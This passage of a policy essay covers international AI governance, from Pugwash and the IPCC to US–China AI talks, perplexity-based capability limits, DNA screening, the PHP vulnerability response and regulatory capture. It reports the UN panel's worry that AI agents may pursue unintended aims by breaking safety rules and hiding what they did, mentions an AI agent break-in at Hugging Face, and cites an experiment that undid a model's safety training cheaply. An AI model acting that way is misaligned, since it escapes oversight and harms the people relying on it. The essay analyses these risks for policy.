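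The treaty that they signed in August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, so it needed no black boxes. British Pugwash credits the 1962 meeting with influencing the treaty, and the black-box idea did reach Khrushchev within months. But the negotiators reached agreement by leaving out the underground tests that the boxes were meant to detect.

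Public pressure may explain more. In *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats* (von Hippel, 2025), the physicist Frank von Hippel argues that politicians are more likely to listen to scientists when the public is engaged. One of his examples is the 1963 treaty, which followed years of alarm about radioactive fallout from tests such as the 15-megaton American explosion at Bikini Atoll in 1954.

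The evidence is better for the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. Many Soviet officials thought missile defences were obviously good because they would save lives. From 1964 American scientists argued at Pugwash that such defences would speed up the arms race, because if one country could shoot down incoming missiles, the other would build more of them to get through. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still rejected this argument when American leaders put it to him in 1967. Five years later the Soviet Union signed the treaty, which limited each country to two defence sites.

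In 1972 Mikhail Millionshchikov, a leading Soviet participant in Pugwash, drafted a report on it for the Soviet Academy of Sciences. According to slides hosted by ICTP, a physics institute in Italy, he listed six agreements as results of Pugwash proposals, including the test ban and the ABM Treaty. He was writing for Soviet readers, so the list was not publicity aimed at the West. But he was assessing work he had taken part in, and the list includes the nonproliferation treaty, which the superpowers had their own strong reasons to want.

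Soviet leaders also had practical reasons to limit missile defences. Their system around Moscow had technical problems, and a treaty would stop an American system that they might have struggled to match. They might have agreed to limits without hearing the scientists' argument. *Pugwash literature review* (Rubinson, 2019) lists the conferences' privacy among the obstacles to research on them. Privacy let participants speak freely, but it also makes their influence hard to prove. Pugwash most likely helped Soviet leaders see sooner that a treaty would serve them.

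### The climate panel's bargain with governments

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, is the usual model for scientific assessment. Its authors are unpaid volunteers who review published research. Governments then approve the summary line by line, and the authors can refuse changes that contradict the evidence. This is slow, but a government that has approved a sentence cannot easily dispute it in negotiations.

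The first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in 1990, helped prepare the UN climate convention of 1992. Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than 60%. Agreement on the facts made treaties easier to negotiate, but countries were still unwilling to bear the cost of large cuts.

Tony Oweke used to negotiate on AI at the United Nations for a bloc of 134 developing countries. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he uses the examples of climate and biodiversity to argue that governments need assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence. He argues that institutions lose authority when they fail to balance the two.

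The IPCC's pace would also be a problem for AI, because its main reports have come five to eight years apart. The table shows how far the compute needed for a given AI capability would fall in that time.

| Time between assessments | If algorithms improve 3× a year | If they improve 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 7 years | Falls by a factor of about 2,200 | Falls by a factor of 10 million |
| 1 year | 3 | 10 |
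| 2 months | 1.2 | 1.5 |

### Two assessments of AI

The governments at Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023 commissioned the International AI Safety Report. An interim edition appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with two short updates between the full editions. Staff from Britain's AI Security Institute coordinate the report.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) is the second edition of a report chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. More than 100 experts contributed to it. An advisory panel included nominees from 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), but the experts had full control over the content. Because governments do not approve the text line by line, the experts can publish every year, but governments are also free to ignore the findings.

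The United States refused to back the report's second edition, although China did, according to the commentary *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026). That edition therefore lacks the support of the country where most of the leading developers are based. The report does not recommend particular policies, so it is hard to trace any law to it.

The report can also identify a danger without predicting how soon it will arrive. Fattahi (2026) notes that the February edition described AI agents reaching the top 5% in cybersecurity competitions. Less than six months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

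The UN General Assembly set up a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. It has 40 members from all regions and support from the UN. Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, so agreement between the panel and the report is weaker confirmation than if they had separate leadership.

The panel's preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, covered seven areas, from AI science to human rights. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned that by the time evidence is clear, it may be too late to act on it. This is Collingridge's dilemma again, which faster reports can reduce but not eliminate.

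The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI did work faster on the Hugging Face break-in. Its brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), appeared on 21 September, two months after OpenAI disclosed the incident. The panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. Its more serious worry was that today's training may give agents unintended aims, which they then pursue by breaking safety rules and hiding what they have done. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat uncertainty about that risk as evidence of safety.

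An assessment published after a two-month delay can still inform a new law, but it comes far too late to help anyone stop an attack. Britain's testers published an incident report within eight days because they had witnessed the events, whereas an international panel has to wait for companies and investigators to release information.

The same UN resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) called it the first dedicated meeting on the subject for all UN members. The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* sets out its mandate, which is to discuss cooperation and share good practice, so there was no reason to expect binding rules from it.

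More than 1,500 written submissions came in beforehand. Brookings, a Washington think tank, reports that governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, or help for countries that lack skills and equipment. Most other groups put safety first. The United States sent a White House adviser, who stressed adoption and economic growth.

These priorities suggest what a lasting institution might have to offer. Many governments would probably value a UN process that helped them train engineers or get access to computing power, and so would have a reason to stay in it, as Keohane's theory requires. In November the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) urged the new co-chairs to use the scientific panel's work to plan the next meeting. No effect on national policy has appeared yet.

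### Red lines from Beijing and Venice

The closest AI counterpart to Pugwash is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), organised by the non-profit Safe AI Forum. Its participants include Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Andrew Yao, one of China's most prominent computer scientists. IDAIS lists meetings in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025.

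In Beijing, the scientists proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, or helping someone build weapons of mass destruction. To enforce these lines, they proposed in Venice that developers be required to show their own governments that a system would not cross them, and that an international body coordinate standards.

The Venice statement, printed in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, suggests that countries could make access to their markets conditional on compliance. This leverage would not depend on who made the chips, so a large market such as the EU's could keep using it long after the chip supply had spread. However, exclusion from a market would do little to stop a military programme or a developer that gives its model away.

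The Venice statement also called for incident reporting, and two years later the United States and China agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. No public evidence connects the statement to the negotiations, and the Hugging Face break-in, only two months before the agreement, is a more obvious cause.

American and Chinese experts also meet through talks on AI and security that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held since 2019. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covers a Brookings discussion in October 2026 about how to run the new official dialogue. Some people work on both scientific assessments and unofficial dialogues. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, for example, worked on the second International AI Safety Report and convenes track-two talks.

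Participants in unofficial dialogues cannot commit a government to anything. Critics see this as a weakness, but it also lets participants explore ideas that an official could not mention without seeming to make an offer. Their usefulness depends on whether their governments listen to them. Soviet scientists at Pugwash could reach their leaders through the Academy of Sciences, a state institution. A Chinese professor with similar contacts may be more useful in a dialogue than a more independent critic without them, though the professor may also be repeating the official line.

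Pugwash also had the advantage that many of its scientists had worked on weapons and knew roughly what was possible. The most advanced AI systems belong to companies, which keep some of them secret, so academics in a dialogue about AI may be discussing capabilities that are already out of date.

### From Lima to Shenzhen

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already made that commitment in 2022, so only China's agreement was new. The two presidents created no way to check compliance. Neither country had much to gain from letting a machine start a nuclear war, so the promise is easier to believe but may have changed little.

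Official contact grew in September 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks did not cover chip export controls. The two countries held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that by the end of Xi's state visit that week, the two governments had agreed to hold more talks and set up the incident channel.

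The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) contrasts Xi's call for safeguards with Trump's resistance to curbs. In November Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum safety rules. Bessent said they also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out "major military actions" autonomously. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) adds that the leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

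This understanding is broader than the one from Lima but also vaguer. Involving a human could mean that an officer studies each target for an hour, or that someone approves a list of hundreds with one click. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it would work.

The American rule restricting China's remote access to chips took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. The two governments reached these understandings while the United States was tightening its chip controls, apparently without trading one for the other. Bessent also said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it can buy with a licence. If so, an offer to sell more would win few concessions.

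Economists use "cheap talk" for messages that require no sacrifice to send and don't bind the sender. They can still be credible when both sides want the same outcome. If an AI agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory and began attacking banks in both countries, China would gain by warning the United States, because American engineers could help stop it. But if the agent came from a secret military project, China might prefer to say nothing. An alert channel should therefore work best for accidents that threaten both countries.

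Even then, the channel needs people to respond to alerts. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Governments also need to learn of incidents before they can warn each other. The main American laws on reporting AI incidents are state laws, and California's would not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. A federal reporting duty might improve the channel more than another summit would.

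### Company limits based on perplexity

Leading companies have also proposed norms. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers adopt common limits on capability, based partly on a measure called perplexity. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) explains it in those terms, and it follows directly from the loss that Gundlach and colleagues used. If p is the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next:

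loss = −(average of ln p)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the correct next piece a probability of one eighth would have a loss of about 2.08 and a perplexity of 8. It would be as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would set a minimum perplexity.

A perplexity limit could avoid the main weakness of compute thresholds. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP reaches the limit today. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a developer could reach it in two years with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would not cover that model, but the perplexity limit still would. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who preferred perplexity to compute alone for a similar reason.

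On 30 November OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, went further in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that companies would need safeguards in place before each step up in capability.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures but identified three drawbacks of using loss as a limit: loss misses much of what makes a model capable, developers could game it, and the limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

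The drawbacks reinforce one another. A developer could stop the first stage of training just short of the limit, then spend ten times as much on reinforcement learning. The finished model could be far better at hacking, but its perplexity score would not change because perplexity is measured before reinforcement learning. Companies would also have to agree on the test text, since the same model scores differently on news articles and computer code.

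Anthropic had already proposed other measures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, where they could check such figures and report incidents.

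These exchanges have produced disclosures as well as promises. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures back to GPT-3.5, although he acknowledged that they would help competitors see where the company stood. Kaplan then published Anthropic's. Disclosures that put a company at a disadvantage are better evidence of good faith than a statement of principle, though neither company has yet given up a model because of a shared limit.

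A perplexity limit would be harder for outsiders to check than a compute limit. Inspectors can count chips without access to a model, but to measure perplexity they need access to the model and proof that it is the one the company is using. A voluntary limit also binds only the developers who accept it. Open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones, so if OpenAI and Anthropic stopped at a limit for a year, developers who had not joined could overtake them.

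## Evidence on defences that do not depend on controlling chips

Governments can also prepare for dangerous capabilities that company limits fail to contain by repairing software, screening orders for synthetic DNA or stockpiling protective equipment. These defences work no matter who makes the chips, so they are the main alternative to investing in governance infrastructure.

### The adaptation buffer

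In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner calls the time available for this work an adaptation buffer, the gap between a dangerous capability first appearing in the most advanced models and becoming widely available. The buffer resembles the critical period in Pilz and colleagues' model, but Toner would count it from when experts can clearly forecast the capability, which may be before any model has it.

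Toner agrees that terrorists might use AI to cause mass deaths, but she objects to trying to keep such capabilities from them indefinitely. Because the cost of a given capability keeps falling, officials would have to watch more and more people with less and less success. She would rather lengthen the buffer and use it well. Developers can lengthen it by keeping new models private for a while and by testing early how much their models would help an attacker.

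*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, by Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a capability that has already spread to a given extent. It sorts defences into those that avoid harmful uses, those that defend against them and those that remedy the damage. In a cyberattack on a hospital, the threat of prosecution might deter the attacker, patched software might block the attack, and offline backups would let doctors recover their records. Two of the paper's five authors, Lennart Heim and Markus Anderljung, also helped write the main case for compute governance, so the two approaches share some supporters.

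### The case against relying on large training runs

Many AI rules assume that dangerous models come from large, visible computing clusters. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) calls this the "Big Compute" paradigm and lists five developments that could undermine it: small models, hidden models, models that users augment after training, decentralised training and open-weight models. Microsoft's small Phi models, for example, learned partly from textbook-style questions written by a larger model and matched competing models about twice their size on some benchmarks.

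Kembery was forecasting, and allowed that small models might stop improving. As remedies, Kembery mostly proposes other kinds of control, over algorithms, scattered computing power and sensitive information. Some of these would be even harder to maintain than control over chips.

Safeguards inside a model offer little protection once its parameters are public. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples for less than $0.20. No compute threshold could catch a change that small. The same method worked on a closed model whose owner let customers fine-tune it, so keeping parameters secret does not fully protect the safeguards either.

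Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue for resilience over nonproliferation in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. A model asked to write a persuasive email often has no way to distinguish marketing from fraud, but an email filter can check the sender and the links. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that nonproliferation is brittle, because if one of the few organisations with a technology leaks it, everyone else will have had no practice defending against it.

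The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and military confrontation, even though governments could control a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, which would leave time to build defences. If change comes faster, those defences would still be useful but may arrive too late.

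### How many months defenders have

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four months, which is the most direct current measure of the buffer defenders have. In 2024 it found lags of 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark. The methods differ, so the two results do not prove that the lag has shrunk, but under either estimate defenders have little time.

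The buffer for a particular danger could be longer than four months. Company testers may spot a capability before release, and many attackers cannot run the largest open models, so they must wait for smaller ones to catch up. But an attacker who can bypass a closed model's safeguards does not have to wait for an open one.

### Screening DNA orders

Building a virus from scratch requires its genetic material, and most laboratories buy long pieces of DNA from specialist companies. Companies that screen orders compare each sequence with a database of dangerous organisms and toxins. If the software finds a match, staff check who the customer is and why they want the DNA before deciding whether to supply it. The check works the same way whether or not an AI model helped the customer.

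The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to screen orders, says they have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. A malicious customer could try the other companies, and screening also fails at companies that do it. In an FBI-approved test, Kevin Esvelt's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. The fragments were harmless on their own and legal to ship. The orders came from a biosecurity organisation, so a stranger might have found the fragments harder to get.

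In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, a Microsoft-led team used AI to redesign dozens of dangerous proteins so that their sequences looked unfamiliar, and many of the new versions got past the screening software. After the toolmakers updated the software, it caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The team held back its results until the updates were ready, which is how Toner intends the adaptation buffer to be used. Nobody made the proteins, so the study could not show which would have been dangerous.

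Screening law has lagged behind screening software. A 2024 American framework, developed under Executive Order 14110, required researchers with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. At the end of 2025 no federal law required every American supplier to screen. British guidance was voluntary, and the European Commission had only just proposed compulsory screening.

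DNA screening also depends on a chokepoint. It works because most customers order long DNA from companies instead of making it themselves. Benchtop DNA printers could let more laboratories make their own, and regulators would then have to get screening built into the machines. This is much like putting governance features on chips, and both are easiest to do while there are few manufacturers.

### The PHP emergency

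Two related flaws in PHP put software repair to a large test in October 2026. PHP is a programming language that runs some 70% of websites, according to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026). With the first flaw, if a web request used up PHP's memory allowance at exactly the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as valid. An attacker could use this to run commands on someone else's server without logging in. The second flaw had similar effects.

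A PHP developer saw the first signs of the memory problem in 2024, while fixing a fault that outside auditors had found. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains why nobody fixed it then. Every solution had drawbacks, such as breaking software built on PHP. The security team was small and made decisions by consensus, and nobody had shown that a real attack was possible. Work stopped and restarted for months, and the foundation now calls the delay "a structural failure".

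On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began an AI-assisted audit of PHP under an OpenAI programme. Twelve days later it reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day. Fixing it became the PHP Foundation's top priority, and the patch came out on 21 October, 71 days after the reports.

The developers had to find every place in the code where the fault could occur and get the repair to users. Getting it to users takes longer for PHP than for a web browser because PHP's developers publish source code, which other organisations package for different systems. Barnes (2026), in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, describes how the team gave those organisations the patch early, helped repair versions it no longer supported and worked with firewall companies to protect sites that were slow to update.

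The flaws' reference numbers leaked online the day before the release, and Chainguard, a distributor, published repaired software more than six hours early. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, reports that the company's chief executive justified this by citing signs of attacks, but finds those signs unconvincing. An early patch protects the people who install it but also shows everyone else where the flaw is. Volker Dusch, who worked on the response, says people can now turn a patch into an attack much faster.

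Some attackers may not have needed the patch, since Amazon recorded an attempt four days before its release, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that mass activity began shortly after the release. GreyNoise counted 209,276 attempts on its monitoring servers by 28 October (*PHP2SHELL Activity 2026*, 2026). Only two succeeded, both from the same address a week after the patch.

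Actual victims were harder to count. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports that attackers compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network linked to the US government. Even so, Whittaker judged that defenders had largely averted a wave of mass hacking. The defence caused disruption, however. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline.

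Preparation was only part of the reason. The security commentator Adrian Sanabria thinks defenders were lucky that the flaws were so hard to exploit, and found that none of the publicly available attack code seemed to work. In December, Irei was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the industry had overreacted. The low number of successful attacks cannot settle that question, because the response probably kept it down.

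The repairs are not finished either. On 19 November PHP patched seven more critical flaws, one of which came from an incomplete October fix (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). AI also adds to the maintainers' work. Between July and October they published 15 vulnerabilities and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. AI helps them sort the reports, but a person still works on every patch.

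### From patch to protection

Suppose that an open-weight model able to find the same flaw had appeared four months, or about 122 days, after Calif's report. The patch took 71 days, which would have left 51 days for people to install it. If the share of servers still vulnerable halves every h days, the share left after t days is

0.5^(t/h)

The last column of the table shows what two more months, or 61 days, would be worth.

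| Time for the vulnerable share to halve | Still vulnerable after 51 days | Still vulnerable after 112 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 3% | Less than 0.1% |
| 30 days | 31% | 8% |
| 90 days | 68% | 42% |

Halving the number of unpatched servers every 10 days instead of every 30 would protect more servers than two extra months of buffer. These rates are illustrative, and real updating slows as careful owners finish and careless ones remain. InfoQ reports that some operators spent the day of the release working out whether they used PHP. Sanabria notes that PHP also runs on old routers and storage devices, many of which may never be updated.

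### When the attacker has the advantage

A software patch can reach millions of machines within days, but people are much harder to protect from a new virus. It took almost 11 months from the publication of the COVID-19 virus's genetic sequence in January 2020 to the first Western approval of a vaccine, and far longer to vaccinate most of the world. A four-month buffer would have run out before that approval. Against a danger like this, delay may help more than anything defenders could do in the time available.

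Numbers also favour the attacker. If a defence stops 97% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is

1 − 0.97ⁿ

which is 26% for 10 attempts and 95% for 100. Getting past one defence is not the same as carrying out a successful attack, and several defences together would do better. But when a single success could kill millions, limiting how many people can try matters as much as stopping those who do.

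Toner accepts much of this. She warns that AI might advance too fast for society to adapt, or that a new technique might suddenly make models already released much more dangerous. She is less hopeful about adapting to AI systems that escape human control, because society has long experience with people misusing tools but none with machines more capable than itself.

It is less clear whether chip controls can provide the delay. They cannot stop someone with eight chips from running a model that is already public. They can slow the companies that train open-weight models, most of them Chinese, but after four years of American controls those companies trail the frontier by only about four months. The gap might have been even smaller without the controls. A developer can delay a model's spread more directly by not publishing its parameters, but this works only if every developer near the frontier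 does the same.

### Shared staff and separate budgets

Chip controls and other defences compete most directly for people. Export-control offices and treaty negotiators need the same engineers who can judge whether a model will help attackers break into a power grid, and the American testing centre has little money to hire them. The cheapest chip controls, such as location checks, would hardly affect spending on vaccines. Guarantee processors or a worldwide inspectorate would cost far more, and might take money from defences that are ready now.

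Restrictions can also hinder defenders. PHP's maintainers had early access to advanced AI because the foundation got the project into OpenAI's programme. A smaller project may have to wait until a comparable model is public. Gomes makes a similar point about poorer countries, many of which can realistically run advanced AI on their own equipment only by downloading open-weight models. He proposes leaving the models open and putting safeguards in the hardware that runs them, though that would again depend on chip features that need years of development. Some critics add that tight control concentrates power.

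Adaptation still needs some of the infrastructure that advocates of control want to build. Defenders need government testers, incident reports and companies that disclose what their unreleased models can do in order to know when a buffer has started. A delay achieves little if nobody has the money or authority to act during it. PHP's developers had their first warning two years before the emergency. Constantin (2026) reports in *A structural failure* that the foundation has since hired more security staff and asked companies that rely on PHP to help pay for the work. The security team has also begun moving from consensus to majority decisions.

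## Evidence that governance infrastructure favours incumbents or invites abuse

A badly designed monitoring system could do much more harm than an unnecessary software patch. It might shield large companies from competition, fall under their influence, attract intruders or give governments a new means of coercion. Any protection against repeal would also make the system harder to correct. Most of the evidence on these dangers comes from outside AI.

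### Fixed costs and falling thresholds

A large company and a small one may need similar lawyers, documents and tests to comply with a rule, but the large one can spread the cost over more sales. A 2021 study for the European Commission, led by the Centre for European Policy Studies, estimated that a maker of high-risk AI products would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality-management system from scratch. The higher figure is 3.3% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of €10 million, and 0.003% for one with €10 billion.

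The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the draft AI Act, warned that a small business could pay up to €400,000 to bring one high-risk product into compliance. CEPS researchers replied that many companies already had a quality-management system and would not face the full cost. The final Act lets the smallest companies set up a simplified one.

For the largest AI models, compliance is cheap compared with training. Suppose an H100 rents for $2 an hour and complying with a rule costs a developer $1 million a year.

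| Training compute | H100-hours at peak speed | Rental cost | Compliance cost as a share of rental |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 28 million | $56 million | 1.8% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.8 million | $5.6 million | 18% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 280,000 | $560,000 | 180% |
| 10²² FLOP | 2,800 | $5,600 | 18,000% |

A rule that starts at 10²⁶ FLOP does little to protect large companies from new rivals, because any rival that crosses the threshold must already be rich. But if regulators lower the threshold to keep up with better algorithms, the paperwork could cost more than training the model. A revenue exemption like California's would spare the small developers that the lower threshold was meant to cover. Regulators could instead give them much lighter requirements, such as registration and incident reports.

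Chip designers would face fixed costs too. If a governance feature cost $100 million to develop, it would add $20 per chip for a company selling 5 million chips and $2,000 per chip for a company selling 50,000. A free design that any company could copy would remove much of that difference.

### Market concentration after the GDPR

Some of the best evidence on how regulation affects market concentration comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which became enforceable on 25 May 2018. For *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites in 2018, appearing as a user in France. They recorded which outside companies each site used for services such as advertising, hosting and counting visitors.

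A week after the deadline, the average site had cut its suppliers by about 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4. Sites tended to keep the biggest ones. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, on which a monopoly scores 10,000, rose by 17%, from 146 to 171. In advertising it rose by 25%, from 348 to 436. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival, then dropped one, kept Google 98.9% of the time.

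Most of the effect had faded by the end of 2018. Overall concentration was within 1% of its old level, though advertising, which regulators had watched most closely, was still 6.3% more concentrated. Johnson and colleagues trust their early figures more than the later ones, because the market was already growing and they had no clean comparison group. Regulators also issued no fines in this market until the end of 2020, so the study cannot show what strict enforcement would have done. The researchers counted how many sites used each supplier and had no data on prices.

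The websites themselves chose to keep the largest suppliers, perhaps because those offered better products or seemed legally safer. Exempting small AI developers from a rule would not prevent customers from favouring large ones in the same way. A hospital worried about its own liability might still prefer a developer with a published safety framework. Free testing by a public institute could help small developers more than an exemption, because it would give them results to show customers.

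### Lobbying and capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry turns regulation to its own advantage. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) considers AI especially prone to it because the technology changes quickly, companies know more than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. The experts mainly feared that companies would secure weak rules, no rules, or rules that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen described companies influencing which issues policymakers discussed, 13 mentioned advocacy, and 10 mentioned influence over academics. These are a small group's impressions from before the current state laws, but they suggest that the experts worried more about too little regulation, whereas critics of entrenchment fear rules that keep competitors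 out.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to block competitors. It adds that many other groups could try to sway a central AI regulator, including teachers, doctors and lawyers whose work AI might replace.

Companies are spending more to influence policy. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. Meta spent another $5.9 million (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). At that rate the four would spend about $54 million a year, more than five times the budget of the American testing centre, though Meta also lobbies on many issues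 besides AI. AI companies and their leaders also donated over $180 million to political groups before the midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026).

Brendan Steinhauser, who heads an AI safety advocacy group, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", although some of the companies favour more oversight, according to the same article. Spending also does not show whether companies get the policies they want. For example, several of the largest technology companies supported the moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate dropped in 2025.

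### The wiretap breach

A 1994 law requires American telephone companies to be able to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. In 2024 investigators found that hackers linked to China, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into several of these companies. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2024), reported that the hackers had stolen call records and intercepted the communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied information that police had requested under court orders. A foreign intelligence service could use such information to learn which of its agents the United States was watching.

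Early news reports described the wiretap systems as the hackers' focus, but officials later called them "one of several targets", according to The Record's *FBI, CISA say Chinese hackers are still lurking in US telecom systems*. The officials' public statements also do not show that the hackers entered through those systems. The breach is therefore weak evidence that building access for the police gives intruders a new way in, though it is better evidence that they will look for the data collected through that access.

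Keeping the information inside government might not make it safer. In February 2026 the FBI began investigating unusual activity on a network it uses to manage wiretaps, and it later classed the breach as a "major incident" (Bloomberg Government, *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’*, 2026). TechRepublic's *FBI Declares Surveillance System Breach a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) links the breach to China.

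Secrecy may have delayed repairs to the telephone networks. In *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, Gallagher (2026) reports that CISA commissioned a study that warned of "major structural vulnerabilities" in June 2022, then withheld it from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden says that publishing it would have given Congress time to impose security standards and prevent the Salt Typhoon breaches. It is hard to know whether he is right, since two former officials told Gallagher that the hackers did not get in through an old telephone protocol, one of the weaknesses the study identified.

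The damage from a similar breach of an AI monitoring system would depend on what the system can do. A rival who stole a chip registry would learn where data centres are. Someone who stole a key for signing chip licences could run chips that should have stopped.

### Nvidia and the alleged backdoor

Governments that buy chips also worry about what the seller's government could do with them. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in its H20 chips (Fortune, 2025). A backdoor is a hidden way to enter or control a device.

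According to TRT World, the regulator said that American lawmakers had called for tracking features on exported chips, and that American experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. heise's *"Sophisticated" backdoors* links the first claim to a bipartisan bill from May 2025, evidently the Chip Security Act.

In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors and opposed adding kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. It called them "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and cited the failure of the Clipper chip. It supported open software that customers could use to monitor their own chips, with their knowledge and consent.

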